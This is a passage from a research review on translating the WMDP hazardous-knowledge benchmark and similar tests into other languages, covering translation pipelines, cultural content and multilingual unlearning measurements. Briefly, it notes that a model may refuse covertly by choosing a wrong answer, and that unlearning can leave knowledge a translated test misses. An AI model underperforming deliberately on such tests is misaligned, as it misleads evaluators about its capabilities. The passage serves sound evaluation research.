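2. A judge model ranks the five from best to worst. It does this five times, and the program changes the order so that each translation appears once in every position.
3. The judge looks at all five again and corrects the top-ranked one if necessary.

This takes 11 model calls per item, compared with six for USI. The method reorders the translations because judge models tend to favour certain positions, but reordering did not remove this bias completely. On the Ukrainian MMLU, the translation in second position got an average rank of 2.06, whereas an unbiased judge would give about 3.

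All four designs can keep the question and its options in the same prompt. Earlier translations often translated them separately, and the paper illustrates the resulting errors with an item from HellaSwag, a benchmark of unfinished passages. In the older Ukrainian translation, the passage stopped after the word "We". Three of the endings continued the sentence, but the correct one repeated "we", so a model could have rejected it for being ungrammatical.

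Instructing the model to avoid such clues does not always prevent them. *MuBench* (2025) prompts the model to translate the whole text, leave the letters A to D unchanged and avoid any wording that reveals the answer, but the Ukrainian sentence about the bed and the blanket came from MuBench. A model may not identify an ordinary verb ending as a clue.

*Recovered in Translation* tested four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on both its own translations and older ones. On MMLU, the new translations raised scores by an average of 0.9 points across seven languages. In Ukrainian, Romanian, Lithuanian, Turkish and Greek, every model gained between 0.6 and 2.3 points. On ARC, the average gain was 2.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the new Ukrainian text better than Global-MMLU's for 62% of the MMLU items and worse for 14%.

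A higher score is only indirect evidence of a better translation, since a new grammatical clue to the correct answer would also raise the score. But the MMLU gains appear in many combinations of model and language, so the older translations probably lowered scores slightly.

Other teams have found less benefit in extra steps. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a set of tasks for AI agents into ten languages and had another model review the translations. It changed fewer than 9% of the text fields, mostly for style. The review made the work take about twice as long and did not measurably improve quality. The translator was a newer model than those used in *Recovered in Translation*, so there may have been less to correct.

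Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to translation. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports producing 79,500 translations of competition mathematics problems, in 20 languages, for less than $50. At that price, translating WMDP's 3,668 items once would cost about $2 per language. WMDP's longer items would cost more, as would a pipeline with 11 calls per item, but the total would still be far less than the $200,000 spent on the English set.

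### Human translation against machine translation

*Recovered in Translation* compares its automated Bulgarian translations with older ones that the same group made with help from professional translators. On MMLU, three of the four models scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower on the automated translation, and the fourth scored 0.2 points higher. All four scored lower on the automated translation of Winogrande, by up to 3.5 points, but higher on those of ARC and HellaSwag. These results don't clearly favour either method.

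Singh and colleagues evaluated 14 models on Global-MMLU and report notable differences between human and machine translations, both in widely used languages and in those with little text. They consider human translation essential for languages with little text because a machine-translated test may not show what a model can do. But professional reviewers post-edited less than 6% of the items in any one language, so their edits could have raised a score by less than six points, even if every edit had turned a wrong answer into a right one.

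The best evidence in favour of machine translation comes from Sapenov and Savelka (2026), in *mmPISA-bench*. They took 25 multiple-choice questions from the PISA school tests, 11 in mathematics and 14 in reading, with official human translations in 43 languages. They then made a second set of translations with Google Translate. GPT-5.1 and two Claude models answered every version five times at each of five settings, most of which varied how much the model reasoned before answering.

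| Models | Human translation | Machine translation | Hardest questions, human | Hardest questions, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 92.3 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 75.6 | 76.7 |

Machine translation did not lower accuracy, even on the hardest questions. If it had made 5% of the answer keys invalid and the models had guessed on those questions, accuracy would have fallen by more than three points. The set has 1,075 combinations of question and language, so a drop that large should have been visible.

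We should not expect the same of WMDP. PISA's questions are hard for 15-year-olds, which is very different from being hard for a virologist. A reading question comes with a passage, so a model can often work out what a badly translated word means, whereas a WMDP option may be a single technical term. PISA's organisers also review their questions for translatability. The researchers made 107,500 calls to the models, but they asked only 25 questions, which can't represent many kinds of translation problem.

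### Separating the causes of a lower score

A lower score in another language can come from translation errors, the model's weaker command of the language, refusals, or the way a program scores the answers. The English score may also be too high because the model memorised the English items in training.

The most direct test for translation error is to correct the translated items and run them again in the same language. An evaluator should correct a random sample, because correcting just the items the model failed can only raise the score, as was true in the Spanish and MGSM experiments.

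Plaza and colleagues suggest a check that takes less work, using back-translation. Software translates a question the model got wrong in Spanish back into English, and the model answers it again. If the answer is still wrong, the translation probably lost something, but if it is right, the problem is more likely the model's Spanish. Back-translation can hide mistakes in names, as it can with chemical names. Software may well turn *Juan Alguacil* back into John Constable, which would make a translation error look like a weakness in the model's Spanish.

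To measure a model's command of a language, researchers can also start with questions written in that language and translate them into English. *MultiLoKo* (2025) did this with questions about local subjects in 31 languages. Ranked from easiest to hardest, the Bengali questions came 26th when the models answered in Bengali but 4th when they answered in English, which suggests that the models' Bengali was the main problem. The Russian questions went from 7th to 21st. This comparison doesn't completely isolate command of the language, because a model may know local facts better in the local language and translation into English can introduce errors.

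Refusal matters more for WMDP than for any of the other benchmarks in this section. An evaluator can count replies without a letter or score the letter probabilities instead, but neither method detects a model that refuses by picking a wrong letter. The evaluator can also translate harmless biology questions in the same way. If the model's score falls only on the hazardous questions, refusal is a likely cause, although the harmless questions may have easier vocabulary. A model may also refuse more often in English than in Swahili, which would make the gap between the two languages look smaller than it is.

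To test the scoring method, an evaluator only needs to score the same saved replies with two programs. This can't reveal a problem with the prompt, such as a model misunderstanding a translated instruction to reply with one letter. To check for that, the evaluator can keep the instruction in English and translate only the item. Programs that use a language model to mark answers also need testing. Caciolai and colleagues found that the instructions for one such program contained only English examples, so it could reject a correct answer because it was in another language.

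WMDP has been public since 2024, so models may have memorised its items. A model that has memorised an English question and its answer will lose some of that advantage when the wording changes, even if the translation is perfect. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* acknowledges that this could widen the apparent gap on MGSM. The usual test for memorisation is to reword the English questions without changing their meaning, but rewording can make a question harder for other reasons. In *MDK12-Bench*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) reworded school examination questions, changed the format of some and altered the accompanying pictures. Six models' scores fell by between 1 and 17 points, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the loss came from memorisation.

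A cleaner test would compare the language gap on public questions with the gap on unpublished ones. For WMDP, Li and colleagues' 122 withheld biology questions could be used if their owners agreed. With so few questions, though, a single score near 80% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

An evaluator can combine several of these comparisons. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original English items, 77% on reworded English ones, 74% on English items back-translated from Swahili, and 66% on the Swahili items. The gap of 14 points then divides into three parts:

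$$80 - 66 = (80-77) + (77-74) + (74-66) = 3 + 3 + 8.$$

The first three points are a rough estimate of the effect of memorisation, the next three of translation damage, and the last eight of weak Swahili, refusals and scoring problems combined. The division is approximate because the effect of any error that back-translation repairs is counted in the last group instead of the middle one, while any error it adds shifts points from the last group to the middle one.

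Caciolai and colleagues divided the gap between English and other languages by cause, though for agent tasks. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, solved between 8.8 and 18.4 percentage points fewer tasks in other languages than in English when they had three attempts at each. They attributed 55% of the gap to the models, 35% to translation defects and 10% to the marking program. If those shares held for each model, translation defects would account for about three to six points. Software sorted most of the failures, and agent tasks are very different from multiple-choice items. Still, translation defects caused a substantial part of the gap, even though the translator was chosen in 2026 and the defects affected fewer than 7% of the translated tasks.

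### Averages and difficult technical items

There is a fairly strong case for relying on current machine translation when the aim is an average score. Google Translate did as well as official translators on the PISA questions, Gemini fixed errors in professional translations of MGSM, and improving the translation of MMLU changed scores by only about one point. Language models have also improved a great deal since Plaza and colleagues' experiment, in which ChatGPT's translation already had fewer faults than Azure's among the questions that GPT-4 failed.

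The main evidence that translation affects difficult questions more than easy ones comes from Zhou and colleagues. They used translation software and GPT-4o to translate their English examination questions, in six subjects including chemistry and biology, into Chinese. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its accuracy hardly changed on easy and medium questions but fell sharply on hard ones, especially in mathematics and physics. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to formulas, technical terms and long chains of reasoning, which give a translator more chances to make mistakes. They also think the model may be sensitive to small changes in wording.

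This evidence is thin because it comes from one small model and the results appear as a chart without exact figures. The questions were also originally in Chinese, and GPT-4o had translated them into English for the main benchmark. The Chinese test was therefore a back-translation, and either translation could have distorted a hard question. Running the model on the original Chinese questions would have shown whether translation was the cause, but Zhou and colleagues don't report doing so. The model comes from a Chinese developer, so weak Chinese seems an unlikely explanation and translation error a more plausible one.

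Both findings can be true, because an average can hide serious damage to a small group of hard items. Suppose a tenth of the items are hard, a model gets 60% of those right, and translation makes the key invalid in a fifth of them. If the model guesses on the damaged items, its accuracy on the hard ones falls by

$$0.2 \times (0.60 - 0.25) = 0.07,$$

or seven points, while its overall score falls by only 0.7. On WMDP's biology items, that is smaller than the sampling error.

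A team that wants to know whether a model is roughly as accurate in German as in English can probably use a good machine translation and check a sample. Hard items matter more for judging whether a model has expert knowledge, since many models already answer the easy ones, but machine translation has not been shown to be good enough for hard items. Repeating the PISA experiment with several hundred graduate-level science items and translations by subject experts would settle much of the question.

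## Questions and wrong answers that depend on place or culture

Even a correct translation can change the answer to an item, because the answer may depend on where readers live. Suppose an American item asks "At how many degrees does water boil at sea level?", with the options 32, 100, 180 and 212. The key is 212, since Americans use Fahrenheit. In an accurate French translation, the answer becomes 100, because French readers use Celsius.

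The translator could add the word "Fahrenheit", which would keep the key valid, but the item would then test whether a French reader knows an American scale. Converting all four options to Celsius would make the question more natural, but probably also easier than the original, because the key would be 100, a round number most people know by heart.

Laws, agencies, products and everyday examples cause similar problems. Many Americans know the antacid brand Tums, which gives them an advantage on an item that asks which compound in Tums neutralises stomach acid. A German reader who knows more chemistry may never have heard of the brand.

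### Unfamiliar distractors

A distractor only works if some readers find it plausible. Take the question "Which of these foods contains the most protein?", with the options peanuts, grits, apples and lettuce. An American who knows little about nutrition might choose grits, a filling maize porridge. A Korean reader who doesn't recognise the word may ignore it, which leaves three options and raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%.

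A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 55% with four options, as calculated earlier. If every item lost a distractor, leaving three believable options, it would score 60%. If only one item in twenty did, the score would rise by about a quarter of a point. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and scores could also fall, since some readers choose an unfamiliar word because they can't rule it out.

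There is some evidence that a language model's accuracy depends on the language of the question, although a model whose training text covers grits may know about them in any language. When *MultiLoKo* compared its local questions with their English translations, the three strongest models scored 3 to 6 points higher on average in the local language. Even the best models gave the right answer in both languages for only 46% of the questions they got right in at least one. Answers had to match a listed answer exactly, so the true overlap may be larger. If the same holds for American subjects, a model may do worse on an item about an American agency in Korean than in English, however good the translation is.

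### Cultural content in MMLU

Besides correcting translations, Singh and colleagues measured how much of MMLU depends on local knowledge. They recruited 200 professional and community annotators to read 2,850 English items, 50 from each of the 57 subjects, and mark whether a correct answer required cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge. At least three people judged each item, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it. Laws and imperial units counted as geographical knowledge, so the boiling-water item would have fit that label.

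| Subject group | Items read | Items that need local knowledge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| All | 2,850 | 792 | 28% |

The paper's text gives 30 science and technology items, but its table gives 23. Only 23 fits the total of 792, and the share is small either way. Among the items with a single region label, 64.5% needed knowledge of North America and 20.4% needed knowledge of Europe.

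The overall figure of 28% weights every subject equally, but some MMLU subjects have many more items than others, so it isn't exactly the share of all 14,000 items.

The annotators found no local content in computer security or clinical knowledge, which are fairly close to the subjects of WMDP. This is encouraging, but they read only 50 items in each subject, and a sample that small is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

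The labels also don't cover distractors, because annotators judged what a reader needs to know to answer correctly. Someone who knows that peanuts are rich in protein can answer the food question without having heard of grits, so annotators would probably have marked it as free of local content, even though one of its options means little to a Korean reader.

### Effects on model rankings

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on all 2,850 items, on the 792 that need local knowledge, and on the other 2,058. Compared with the ranking on all items, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the local items, moving 7.3 places in total. On the other items, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total.

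Part of this difference would appear even if local content had no effect. The 2,058 items make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking is bound to be similar to the full set's, while chance has more effect on a ranking based on 792 items. More than half of the local items are from the humanities, so a model good at history could rise for that reason alone. Four models changed rank on the local items even in English, where translation can't be the cause.

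A smaller version of the benchmark, with 200 items of each kind per language, reduces these problems. Rankings still changed more on the local items, particularly in languages with little text, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Local content seems to explain only a small part of the differences in scores between languages. Among languages with little text, the standard deviation of models' scores across languages was 6.8 points on the local items and 6.4 points on the others.

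### Where hazard items may be local

No known study has labelled WMDP's items this way. If they needed local knowledge as often as MMLU's science and technology items do, about 90 of the 3,668 would need it. The true number could well be higher, because WMDP's writers started from the steps an attacker would have to complete, some of which depend on local conditions, whereas MMLU's science group includes subjects that are the same everywhere, such as abstract algebra.

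Local content can be common in examinations on practical subjects. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024) collects 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from school, university, professional and licensing examinations. It classes 18.8% of them as explicitly regional, meaning they concern local laws, regulations or procedures, 16.4% as cultural, and 30.4% as possibly needing some regional knowledge. The remaining 34.4% have answers that should be the same everywhere.

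These shares are much higher than MMLU's partly because Romanou and colleagues sought out regional material. They also labelled whole examinations instead of single questions, so a universal question in a licensing examination counts as regional. Still, they treated clinical guidelines as regional knowledge, while Singh's annotators found nothing local in 50 clinical questions. The heart works the same way everywhere, but which treatment to try first may vary by place. The answers to hazard questions about procedures may also vary.

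Questions about regulations are the most obvious examples, since a limit or permit in one country may not exist in another. Laboratory practice also varies. American laboratories usually report blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre, while British ones use millimoles per litre, so a normal reading is about 90 in the United States and 5 in Britain. Questions that name a supplier or brand have the same weakness as the question about Tums.

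Infrastructure also differs between countries. A household socket supplies about 120 volts in the United States and 220 in South Korea. In cybersecurity, the right answer can depend on which software is in common use. Korean government offices have long relied on a Korean word processor, so the most familiar document format in Seoul may be unknown in Washington. Software and regulations also change over time. Singh and colleagues found that only 2.4% of the MMLU items had answers that might change over time, and none of those were in science and technology, but this is weak evidence about items on current software.

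Local content probably affects an overall WMDP score less than invalid keys do. If 3% of the items were local and a model's accuracy on them fell by 20 points in translation, its total score would fall by 0.6 points. But local items may be concentrated in one part of the test. If they made up a tenth of the 408 chemistry items, the same drop in accuracy would lower the chemistry score by two points. That is still within the sampling error, but the effect could mislead someone who looked only at the items on obtaining materials.

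### Changing the setting as well as the language

If a translator keeps the American setting, the question tests whether a model can recall American facts in another language. Transcreation replaces the setting with a local one, so the question tests recall of the equivalent local facts. An English original and a transcreated Korean version differ in both language and setting, so comparing a model's scores on the two can't show which difference affected them.

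Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a benchmark by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Its 1,235 tasks are open requests rather than multiple-choice questions. Each is designed to draw harmful information from a model, on subjects that include weapons, political violence and crime. A panel of three language models checks each reply against up to seven yes-or-no criteria, giving the most serious ones up to three times the weight. Scores run from 0, for a safe refusal, to 100.

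The researchers wrote 565 of the tasks without reference to any country and tested them in English and Korean. The other 670 mention particular institutions, people or places, and each has four versions:

- English with an American setting
- Korean with an American setting
- English with a Korean setting
- Korean with a Korean setting

Native Korean speakers translated the requests, replaced American references with comparable Korean ones, and translated the result back into English as a check. They adapted the marking criteria in the same way.

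Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the average harm score by about 10 points on tasks with no specified country. On tasks that specified one, switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4 points. The 4-point figure is less clear because the paper defines it in one place as an average over both languages and in another as the effect in English only. The language and setting effects weren't additive for every model. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the language effect was 7 to 8 points smaller when the setting was Korean.

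The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models were safer in Korean. Red-teamers (people who test a model by attacking it) had refined the requests against mostly American models, and translation may have lost some of the wording that made them effective. Lee and colleagues tested this by reducing each request to one or two plain sentences. This time they measured the share of requests that models complied with, and the average difference between English and Korean shrank to about one point. Closed models such as GPT-5.2 still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but five open models complied more often, by 6 points. Models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often.

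These numbers can't predict accuracy on translated WMDP items. A reply can get a low harm score because the model refused or didn't know the answer, or because the request was less persuasive. The results also cover only one pair of languages and countries. The four-version design is more useful, and a team could apply it to multiple-choice items. The following accuracies, in per cent, are invented.

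| Language of the item | American facts | Korean facts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 68 |
| Korean | 72 | 74 |

The model scores eight points lower in Korean than in English on American facts, but six points higher on Korean facts. A team that translated only the American items would see only the drop and might conclude that the model performs worse in Korean overall. Each column tests the same facts in both languages, so the difference within it comes from language if the translation is sound. Differences between the columns are harder to interpret because the facts also change, and the Korean ones may be more difficult.

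Transcreation also needs more care with a multiple-choice item than with an open request, because it can change the key. For an item on the voltage of a household socket, with options of 50, 120, 220 and 400 volts, moving the setting from the United States to South Korea changes the key from 120 to 220. Replacing only an unfamiliar distractor is safer. In the Korean version of the food question, a local rice porridge could replace grits and peanuts would still be the key, although the porridge might be more or less tempting than grits.

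Literal translation is better for measuring unlearning, because a transcreated item would test a different fact from the one removed. The translator should make the setting explicit by adding "in the United States" or "Fahrenheit" where the English item only implies it, and should add the same words to the English version. Transcreation makes more sense for testing a model's knowledge of conditions in Korea.

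### Tests written separately in each language

Another option is to write new questions in each language. MultiLoKo has 500 newly written questions in each of 31 languages, based on widely read Wikipedia articles about local subjects. The questions have short written answers instead of options. For comparison, MultiLoKo also includes translations of the English questions into the other 30 languages. A model's scores on the local and translated questions in the same language differed by as much as 22 points, but the ranking of models by average score across all languages stayed the same.

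This doesn't contradict the ranking changes that Singh and colleagues found, because they ranked models within each language, where chance and local strengths have more influence. Averaging over 31 languages smooths out many of those differences. For a hazard benchmark, a 22-point gap in one language would matter far more than a stable ranking.

Local tests also seem to match users' opinions better than translated tests do. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compares model scores with votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, a test written in Chinese, and 0.47 to 0.49 for two translations of MMLU. According to *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), a similar comparison in Korean found a smaller difference, 0.94 for a local test and 0.86 for a translated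 one.

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) objects that the study of 2,000 benchmarks didn't control for the models' general strength, which could account for part of the difference. Votes for helpful or pleasant replies are also a poor standard for a test of hazardous knowledge, because a question can measure that knowledge well without predicting which chatbot people prefer.

The main drawback of separately written tests is that their items are not parallel, so a difference in scores between two languages may only mean that one set of questions was easier. In MultiLoKo, models had their second-highest average score in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, ahead of many languages with far more training text. The researchers suspect that the Tagalog questions were simpler. INCLUDE has the same problem because its examinations range from middle school tests to professional licensing exams, and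 the mix varies by language.

MultiLoKo also translated its local questions into English, which recovers some of this comparability but brings back the risk of translation errors. When it replaced human translations of the English questions with Google Translate's, every model's average score fell, by up to six points. Google Translate had caused no such fall on the PISA questions. Local questions contain many names, and a written answer has to match the listed one exactly, so a model can lose the point because a name was mistranslated, even if it would have answered the original question correctly.

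## Tests of hazardous knowledge in several languages so far

Research papers on multilingual safety and unlearning seem to contain no WMDP-style scores in languages other than English, though developers and government institutes may have measured them privately. Some researchers have given models harmful requests in many languages, which tests willingness to help more than knowledge. Others have tested knowledge in many languages, but they used school chemistry or invented facts instead of hazardous knowledge.

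### Harmful requests

According to *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), safety research still focuses disproportionately on English. The multilingual safety tests the paper lists measure how models respond to harmful requests. One of them, XSafety, covers ten languages.

Native speakers translated or checked the requests in MultiJail and ROK-FORTRESS. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* describes a further set of 500 English requests, which GPT-4o translated into nine languages.

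A common score for these tests is the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful reply. Like the harm scores in ROK-FORTRESS, this rate is a poor measure of what a model knows.

### School chemistry as a stand-in

The closest published work to a translated WMDP is an experiment by Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*. They wanted to remove a model's knowledge of a subject in every language while training on only a few languages. Citing reproducibility and safety, they used high school chemistry items as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The items came from MMMLU, the professionally translated version of MMLU, which has 203 of them in each language, about half as many as WMDP has in chemistry. They used another 2,000 items per language, on history and law, to test whether the models could still answer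 questions on other subjects.

They relied on MMMLU's translators and report no check of their own. That is probably a smaller risk here than with WMDP. Gema and colleagues found only one fault in the 100 English high school chemistry items they checked, and the terms in school chemistry are far more common than those in a hazard benchmark.

The experiment first trained three small open models on all the items in every language of the test, so that there was knowledge to remove. The unlearning then used only the English, Spanish and Portuguese items. Llama 3.1 8B was tested in seven languages, Qwen2.5 7B in 12 and BLOOM 7B in eight.

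A language model processes text through a series of layers, and this Llama model has 32. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu expected unlearning to carry over between languages best when applied to the middle layers, where a question produces similar activity whatever its language. To find those layers, they gave each model the same chemistry items in several languages and measured how similar its activity was across them. They then applied RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, to one layer at a time.

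The table gives Llama's accuracy in per cent. The "English only" column comes from a simpler method, which trained the whole model to make the correct English answers less likely.

| Language | Chemistry before | Chemistry, English only | Chemistry, RMU at layer 9 | History and law before | History and law, RMU at layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 28 | 2 | 84 | 77 |
| Spanish | 74 | 55 | 2 | 66 | 63 |
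| Portuguese | 74 | 43 | 1 | 58 | 56 |
| German | 68 | 48 | 1 | 58 | 49 |
| French | 78 | 49 | 1 | 63 | 57 |
| Hindi | 64 | 48 | 0 | 23 | 20 |
| Italian | 80 | 49 | 2 | 62 | 61 |

English-only unlearning brought chemistry accuracy close to chance in English but left it between 43% and 55% in the other languages. An evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the remaining knowledge. Applying the same method in Hindi alone reduced accuracy in Hindi from 64% to 2% and did not change it in any other language.

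RMU at layer 9 lowered the chemistry scores in all seven languages, including the four not used in training. Replacing the three training languages with German, French and Italian gave almost the same result. At layer 30, near the end of the model, RMU had hardly any effect.

The results for layer 2 show why a translated hazard test needs harmless questions in the same language. The model lost its ability to answer German questions, whether hazardous or harmless. Its score fell to zero in chemistry and from 58% to 1% in history and law. Without the history and law questions, the chemistry result would have looked like complete success.

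### Scores below chance

The chemistry scores at layer 9, 0 to 2%, are too low for a model that has only forgotten its chemistry. A model that guessed would score about 25%, and rarely below 19% on 203 items. The scores suggest that the model either no longer gave a recognisable answer to chemistry questions or avoided the correct letter. Llama also scored only 3% to 12% in chemistry before training on any of the items. The scoring therefore seems to mark many answers wrong for reasons unrelated to chemistry, and Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu do not explain why.

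They also examined the probability that the model gave to the correct answer partway through its layers. In English it fell from 29% to 1.5%, which they take as evidence that the knowledge is gone rather than hidden. But the probability was 23% before the model had trained on the items, so most of the fall goes beyond undoing what the model learned from them. The fall may be another sign that the model broke down on chemistry questions.

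The evidence that knowledge was removed across languages comes largely from Llama. Even after training, BLOOM scored no more than 20% in chemistry in any language, so its fall to zero is not evidence that it lost knowledge. Qwen fell from between 31% and 52% to between 11% and 26%, which is again mostly below chance. Llama's English-only results are easier to interpret than its layer 9 results because the English-only scores stayed above chance.

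The design also hides translation errors. The researchers trained and tested the models on the same translated items and keys, so a model could learn the marked answer to a faulty item as well as to a sound one. If a German translation had dropped the "not" from "Which of these is not a metal?", the model could still learn that the marked answer is C. If a team gave translated WMDP items to an ordinary model that had not been trained on them, each invalid key would lower the model's score.

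### How unlearning studies translated invented facts

Most multilingual unlearning studies use facts about invented people, because a model cannot have learned those facts anywhere else. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, worked in ten languages, using Google's translation software on TOFU, the set of questions about fictional authors, and on a set of questions about national stereotypes. Native speakers read 100 samples per language, found the meaning accurate and suggested only small changes of style. According to the paper, the sentences are typically very short, which makes complex errors less likely. WMDP items are often long, so the result may not hold for them.

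Finding no errors of meaning in 100 samples is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also removed facts about only two authors, who account for 40 of TOFU's 4,000 questions. Those 40 mattered most, but a random sample of 100 would include only one of them on average. Checking all 40 in each language would have taken less work and supported the results much better.

Farashah and colleagues found that their model consistently did best in English on general measures of usefulness. They acknowledge that they could not tell how much of this gap came from the questions originally being in English and how much from the model being weaker in other languages.

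Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *μ²-Bench*, took more care over individual terms. Their 5,000 questions concern 250 invented people. GPT-5.4-mini translated the questions into 11 languages, using a prompt that supplied key terms with their definitions and translations prepared beforehand, which is a good safeguard against choosing the wrong sense of a word. Google's software then translated each question back into English, and people compared the result with the original. The people comparing them didn't need to read Urdu or Latvian, but this check can miss an error that back-translation reverses.

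An earlier study, *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), built its questions from seven sentence patterns. GPT-4o translated the patterns and the vocabulary separately, so each kind of question has the same wording throughout a language. But one badly translated pattern would spoil a seventh of the questions in that language, and adding more questions built from the same patterns would not reduce that share.

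The 2025 study also found a scoring problem that could affect a translated hazard test with written answers. After English-only unlearning, Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. The scoring program compared the words of each reply with a reference answer in the language of the question, so it gave zero in English, German, Korean and Russian even when a Chinese reply contained the right fact. These scores made the model appear to have forgotten everything. Multiple-choice items largely avoid this problem because the letter C is the same in Chinese and German replies.

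### How much unlearning carried over

Farashah and colleagues found that unlearning mostly affected the language they applied it in. With one method, removing facts in English lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.98 to 0.00 in English, from 0.96 to 0.24 in French and from 0.98 to 0.86 in Hindi.

These figures need a baseline, as multiple-choice scores need the chance level. A model that had never seen the facts gave the correct answer a probability of 0.31 in Hindi, but only 0.08 to 0.13 in the other nine languages. The Hindi answers may be more predictable because they repeat more of the question, or because the model splits Hindi words into many small pieces that are easy to guess one after another. The share of the learned knowledge that remained in Hindi was therefore

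$$\frac{0.86 - 0.31}{0.98 - 0.31} \approx 82\%,$$

compared with about 16% in French.

On the multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, by contrast, the model chose fewer stereotyped answers in all the languages tested after unlearning in English. But the training had encouraged it to choose an option marked "Unknown", which is different from making it lose a fact. WMDP items don't have such an option, so this result is a poor guide to how a model would answer them after unlearning in English.

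In their 174-language study, Skow and colleagues corrected for the baseline by comparing every unlearned model with one that had never learned the facts. The table shows the percentage of the learned knowledge that each method removed.

| Method | Question and answer in the source language | Only the question in another language | Both in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 |
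| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 |

A figure above 100 means the correct answer became less likely than in a model that had never learned it. RMU removed the facts completely in the source language, but only about 63.5% of them on average when both the question and the answer were in another language. It removed at least 90% in just 18% of the other languages. This matters for WMDP because researchers introduced RMU and WMDP together and tested RMU on English questions.

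A translated multiple-choice item probably falls somewhere between the last two columns. The figures still can't be used to predict results on WMDP, because they measure the probability of a written answer, and the facts come from invented author profiles, short stories and biographies, some of real people.

Skow and colleagues also tested their way of choosing source languages on 100 human-translated news documents, with versions in eight languages including Swahili and Bengali. The method improved unlearning there too, so its benefit does not depend on the facts being invented.

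### Invalid items before and after unlearning

Translation errors affect a comparison of scores before and after unlearning differently from a single score. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a translated test is 60% before unlearning and 35% after it. Suppose also that 10% of the items have invalid keys, and that the model guesses on those items both times. The observed scores are

$$0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 25 = 56.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 35 + 0.1 \times 25 = 34.$$

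The drop appears to be 22.5 points instead of 25. With guessing on the invalid items ($q = 0.25$), the earlier formula for observed accuracy can be rearranged as

$$a - 0.25 = (1-e)(p - 0.25).$$

Accuracy above chance therefore shrinks by a tenth in both scores, from 35 points to 31.5 before unlearning and from 10 to 9 after it. The ratio of after to before is unchanged, because the factor $1-e$ cancels:

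$$\frac{10}{35} = \frac{9}{31.5} \approx 29\%.$$

An evaluator who used this ratio would correctly conclude that about 29% of the measured knowledge remained, without knowing how many items were invalid.

This works only if the same items fail before and after unlearning, and the model guesses on them both times. The failed items must also be a random sample of the test, so answer keys can't be more likely to fail on facts that the model knew or that the unlearning missed. The table shows what happens when these assumptions are wrong.

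| Situation | Before | After | Knowledge that appears to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invalid items | 60 | 35 | 29% |
| 10% invalid, guesses both times | 56.5 | 34 | 29% |
| 10% invalid, often picks the old key before unlearning but guesses afterwards | 60 | 34 | 26% |
| 10% invalid, and unlearning had missed the facts behind those items | 56.5 | 31.5 | 21% |

In the third row, the model scores as well on the invalid items as on the rest before unlearning, perhaps because it has memorized the English versions. Once it loses that memorized knowledge, it answers at chance, which makes the unlearning look slightly more effective than it was.

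The error in the last row is larger and quite plausible. Rare technical terms are especially easy to mistranslate, and unlearning may also work least well on them if its training text seldom mentions them. The translated test would then miss some of the remaining knowledge, and the model would look safer than it is.

In the chemistry experiment, English-only unlearning cut Llama's English score from 86% to 28%, leaving about 5% of its accuracy above chance. The model kept 37% of its accuracy above chance in Portuguese, 59% in Hindi and 61% in Spanish. Randomly scattered translation errors would not produce gaps this large. These ratios are approximate because the model sometimes scored far below the 25% chance level, so the true floor may be lower. For the same reason, the ratio is meaningless for the layer 9 scores, where it would be negative.

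Ratios are also less precise than they look. If a model scored 34% on WMDP's 408 chemistry items after unlearning, sampling error would give a range of about 29% to 39%. Even if the score before unlearning were known exactly, the share of knowledge that appeared to remain could be anywhere from about 14% to 43%. A difference between a share of 29% in one language and 21% in another could easily be due to chance.

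## Producing and checking a translation of hazardous questions

A team that translates hazardous questions needs reviewers who can check the science in the target language, but each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak. That risk matters less for the published WMDP items, which anyone can already read, than for the 122 withheld biology questions and the private tests that developers and governments hold.

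### Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum

The most relevant guidance is *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a short brief from the Frontier Model Forum. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop AI models, so they have an interest in how others test those models.

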